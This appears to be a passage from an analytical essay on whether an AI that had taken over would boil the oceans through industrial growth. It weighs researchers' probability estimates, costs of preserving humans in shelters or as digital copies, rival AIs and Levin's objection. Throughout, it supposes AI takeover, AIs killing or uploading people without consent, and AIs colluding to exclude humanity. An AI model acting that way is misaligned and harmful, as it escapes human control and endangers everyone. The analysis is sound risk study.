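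The first number, the chance that the AI has any concern, matters most. The table changes only that number and keeps Greenblatt's 15% chance that concern is not enough.

| Chance that the AI cares at least slightly | Whose view | Chance that industrial expansion is not held back |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Greenblatt | 28% |
| 50% | Greenblatt's rough figure for kindness alone, without trade | 58% |
| 10 to 15% | A reader of his notes | about 90% |

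Soares would put the probability even lower. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Training might give it some attachment to people, but a superintelligence could satisfy a slightly distorted version of that attachment with something that was no longer human. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction from AI above 90% if governments do not intervene soon, though that estimate covers every way an AI could kill people.

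Christiano finds this overconfident. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and sees many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care, but considers 10% too low.

Nobody can settle this question with present evidence. Today's AI systems usually behave as if they care about people, but Soares replies that a system can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. The trade argument is weaker than Greenblatt's numbers suggest, because someone elsewhere would have to be willing to pay for our survival, and the AI would have to act now on the prospect of payment. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would sell stored copies of human minds to aliens, but that would not help people who wanted to keep living on Earth.

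### The cheapest way to keep people alive

An AI could keep people alive without keeping the Earth habitable. It might move them into sealed shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, if that proves possible. Greenblatt ranks these options by the resources they would take. The last column uses Ord's figure to show how long a delay would lose the same amount of resources.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Equivalent delay |
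|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth of long-run resources | 5 years |
| People in shelters | Probably less than a month's delay, or one part in 60 billion | 1 month |
| Digital copies of people | About a trillionth, perhaps less | 2 days |

If an AI were willing to give up one part in 100 billion, that would be enough for the copies but not for a full month's delay for the shelters. Even an AI willing to give up more than enough to save the whole Earth might choose an option that required less, if it only wanted humanity to continue in some form.

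How much building shelters for people would delay the AI depends on when it built them. Growing all of one person's food under lamps takes roughly 10 kilowatts, because crops turn only a few per cent of the light into food. Feeding eight billion people this way would take 80 TW, four times what the world uses now. If the AI's industry were running at 660 TW and doubling every year, this would use an eighth of its power and delay its growth by about two months. At 12,000 TW, the delay would be less than four days. The AI would therefore save time by not building any shelters until its factories had passed the runaway threshold. The ocean warms slowly enough that most people might still be alive by then, but they would lose nearly everything outside the shelters.

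Sheltering everyone would also take more resources than sheltering a few. An AI that cared only about the survival of the species could house ten thousand people and let the rest die, which in Greenblatt's terms would be mass death without extinction.

Digital copies raise the question of whether the people copied have survived. Greenblatt counts someone as alive only if they agreed to the copying or would accept it on reflection, and he counts a stored copy that nobody ever runs as a death. An AI that cared only slightly about keeping people alive might copy them without asking. One reader of his notes suggested that many people, especially religious people, would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens.

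### Impatience, rivals and mistakes

Some AIs would care slightly about people and still destroy the Earth. Greenblatt's first example is an impatient AI, which would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. He notes that such an AI is less dangerous in other ways. A takeover might take so long that most of what the AI wanted would no longer be valuable to it by the end, so it would have more reason to accept a deal with people.

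Even a patient AI would lose much more by delaying if it had rivals. Suppose that two AIs have equal industries that double every year, and one of them pauses for a month to protect the climate. If both then grow at the same rate, the AI that paused ends up with 48.6% of the total instead of 50%. This loss, about 3% of what it would have had, is more than a billion times what an AI with no rivals would lose from the same delay. If industry doubled every three months, the AI that paused would lose over 11%. If the two AIs went to war, it could lose everything because of the pause.

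Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. The danger resembles the race between two industrial holders who both prefer a cool planet, except that the AIs would hardly need one. The conflict might also extend into space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, lists races to grab space resources among the challenges that fast AI progress could bring.

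The AIs could avoid the loss by agreeing to pause together. Greenblatt lists failure to coordinate as a separate condition for this reason, and several people in the forum discussions expect superintelligent AIs to be much better than governments at making binding agreements. But the AIs could also agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out. Coordination protects people only if at least one AI asks for people to be protected and the others don't mind much.

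An AI could also fail to slow down by mistake. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on very small priorities outside their main work, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some attention and nobody gets round to it. He thinks it unlikely, but plausible, that an AI would care slightly about people, know it, and never act on it. An AI with enough copies of itself should handle such priorities more easily than a company does. But a mistake about the climate would be harder to correct than most, because the damage may become irreversible while the temperature still looks tolerable.

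### Levin's objection

In 2026 John-Clark Levin, who writes about AI, objected that people would fight the AI rather than let it boil the oceans. Either they would defeat it before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Industry could kill billions by accident only if the AI cared just enough about people to take power without killing them, perhaps with extra effort, but not enough to mind killing them afterwards. Levin finds that combination unlikely.

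He therefore expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Among those with any deaths, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill about a third or a half. Societies can also hold out for a long time and then collapse suddenly, because hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and people then have very little protection.

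Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives, living as if in a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. These figures include futures without an AI takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Like Greenblatt's, his numbers are personal judgements.

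Greenblatt's scenario already allows for some of this. He counts deaths from the fighting separately, as part of the takeover, and guesses that it would kill about a quarter of the people whom industrial expansion would otherwise have spared. The AI already has effectively all power by the time the factories spread, so people may be unable to resist. Levin differs in expecting the fighting to be far deadlier. He may be right, but an AI strong enough to win easily could also disarm people with little effort instead of killing them.

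The physics of warming partly supports Levin's view that halfway outcomes are unlikely. At a hundred times today's energy use, Earth would warm by about another 3 °C, and most people would probably survive. Energy use would reach the runaway threshold after growing another sixfold, which takes between two and three doublings. Unless something stopped it, fast-growing industry would pass within a few years through the range where only some regions are habitable. But an AI that cared slightly could stop it there, and might accept a planet where only the cooler countries were habitable.

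Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses in galaxies at all. He says that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona rather than carrying out a careful plan. Greenblatt expects the pressure to build capable systems to remove most obvious irrationality. An AI able to run a planet's industry would probably be good at planning, but its motives could still be unstable. If Levin is right, the small size of the AI's loss from slowing down offers much less protection, because the AI would not be weighing its losses.

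### The same test for companies and states

If people keep control of AI, they may still have to decide whether to slow down, and delay is expensive for companies. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, postponing a project by a month costs about 0.8% of its value. The largest technology companies will probably invest about $700 billion in 2026, so delaying all of that investment by a month would cost them more than $5 billion.

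Later damage hardly counts in such calculations. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of harm in fifty years is worth less than a cent today. Governments use lower rates, often around 3%, at which the same harm counts for about 23 cents. But their leaders may not look past the next election, and governments also have military rivals. A state that paused for a month while a hostile neighbour kept building would face the same loss as the AI that paused, and probably fear it more.

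But the people who run companies and states need food, water and tolerable air, so their concern for a habitable Earth is far stronger than the slight motivation that Greenblatt hopes for in an AI. If the economy doubled every year, the danger would also arrive during their careers. If growth were slower, expansion would be harder to resist, because each year's expansion would bring immediate benefits and leave most of the harm to later governments.

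A commenter on *on eating the sun*, a forum discussion about dismantling the Sun for its materials, argues that under any even vaguely democratic system, humanity would destroy the Sun only for a very bad reason, such as a fanatical dictatorship coming to power, because most people will want to live on Earth in their own bodies. Such voters would presumably defend the Earth's climate too. But most voters already want a stable climate, and carbon dioxide emissions have still risen, because each country gains by leaving the sacrifice to others.

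A single AI with no rivals could find it easier to limit its own growth than two hundred states would, because nobody could take advantage of its restraint. But people would have no leverage over it beyond whatever concern it had for them. They can put pressure on a government by voting, striking or refusing to pay taxes. Strikes and unpaid taxes would lose most of their force once machines did the work and produced the revenue, so people would have to secure limits on industry while governments still needed their labor and taxes.
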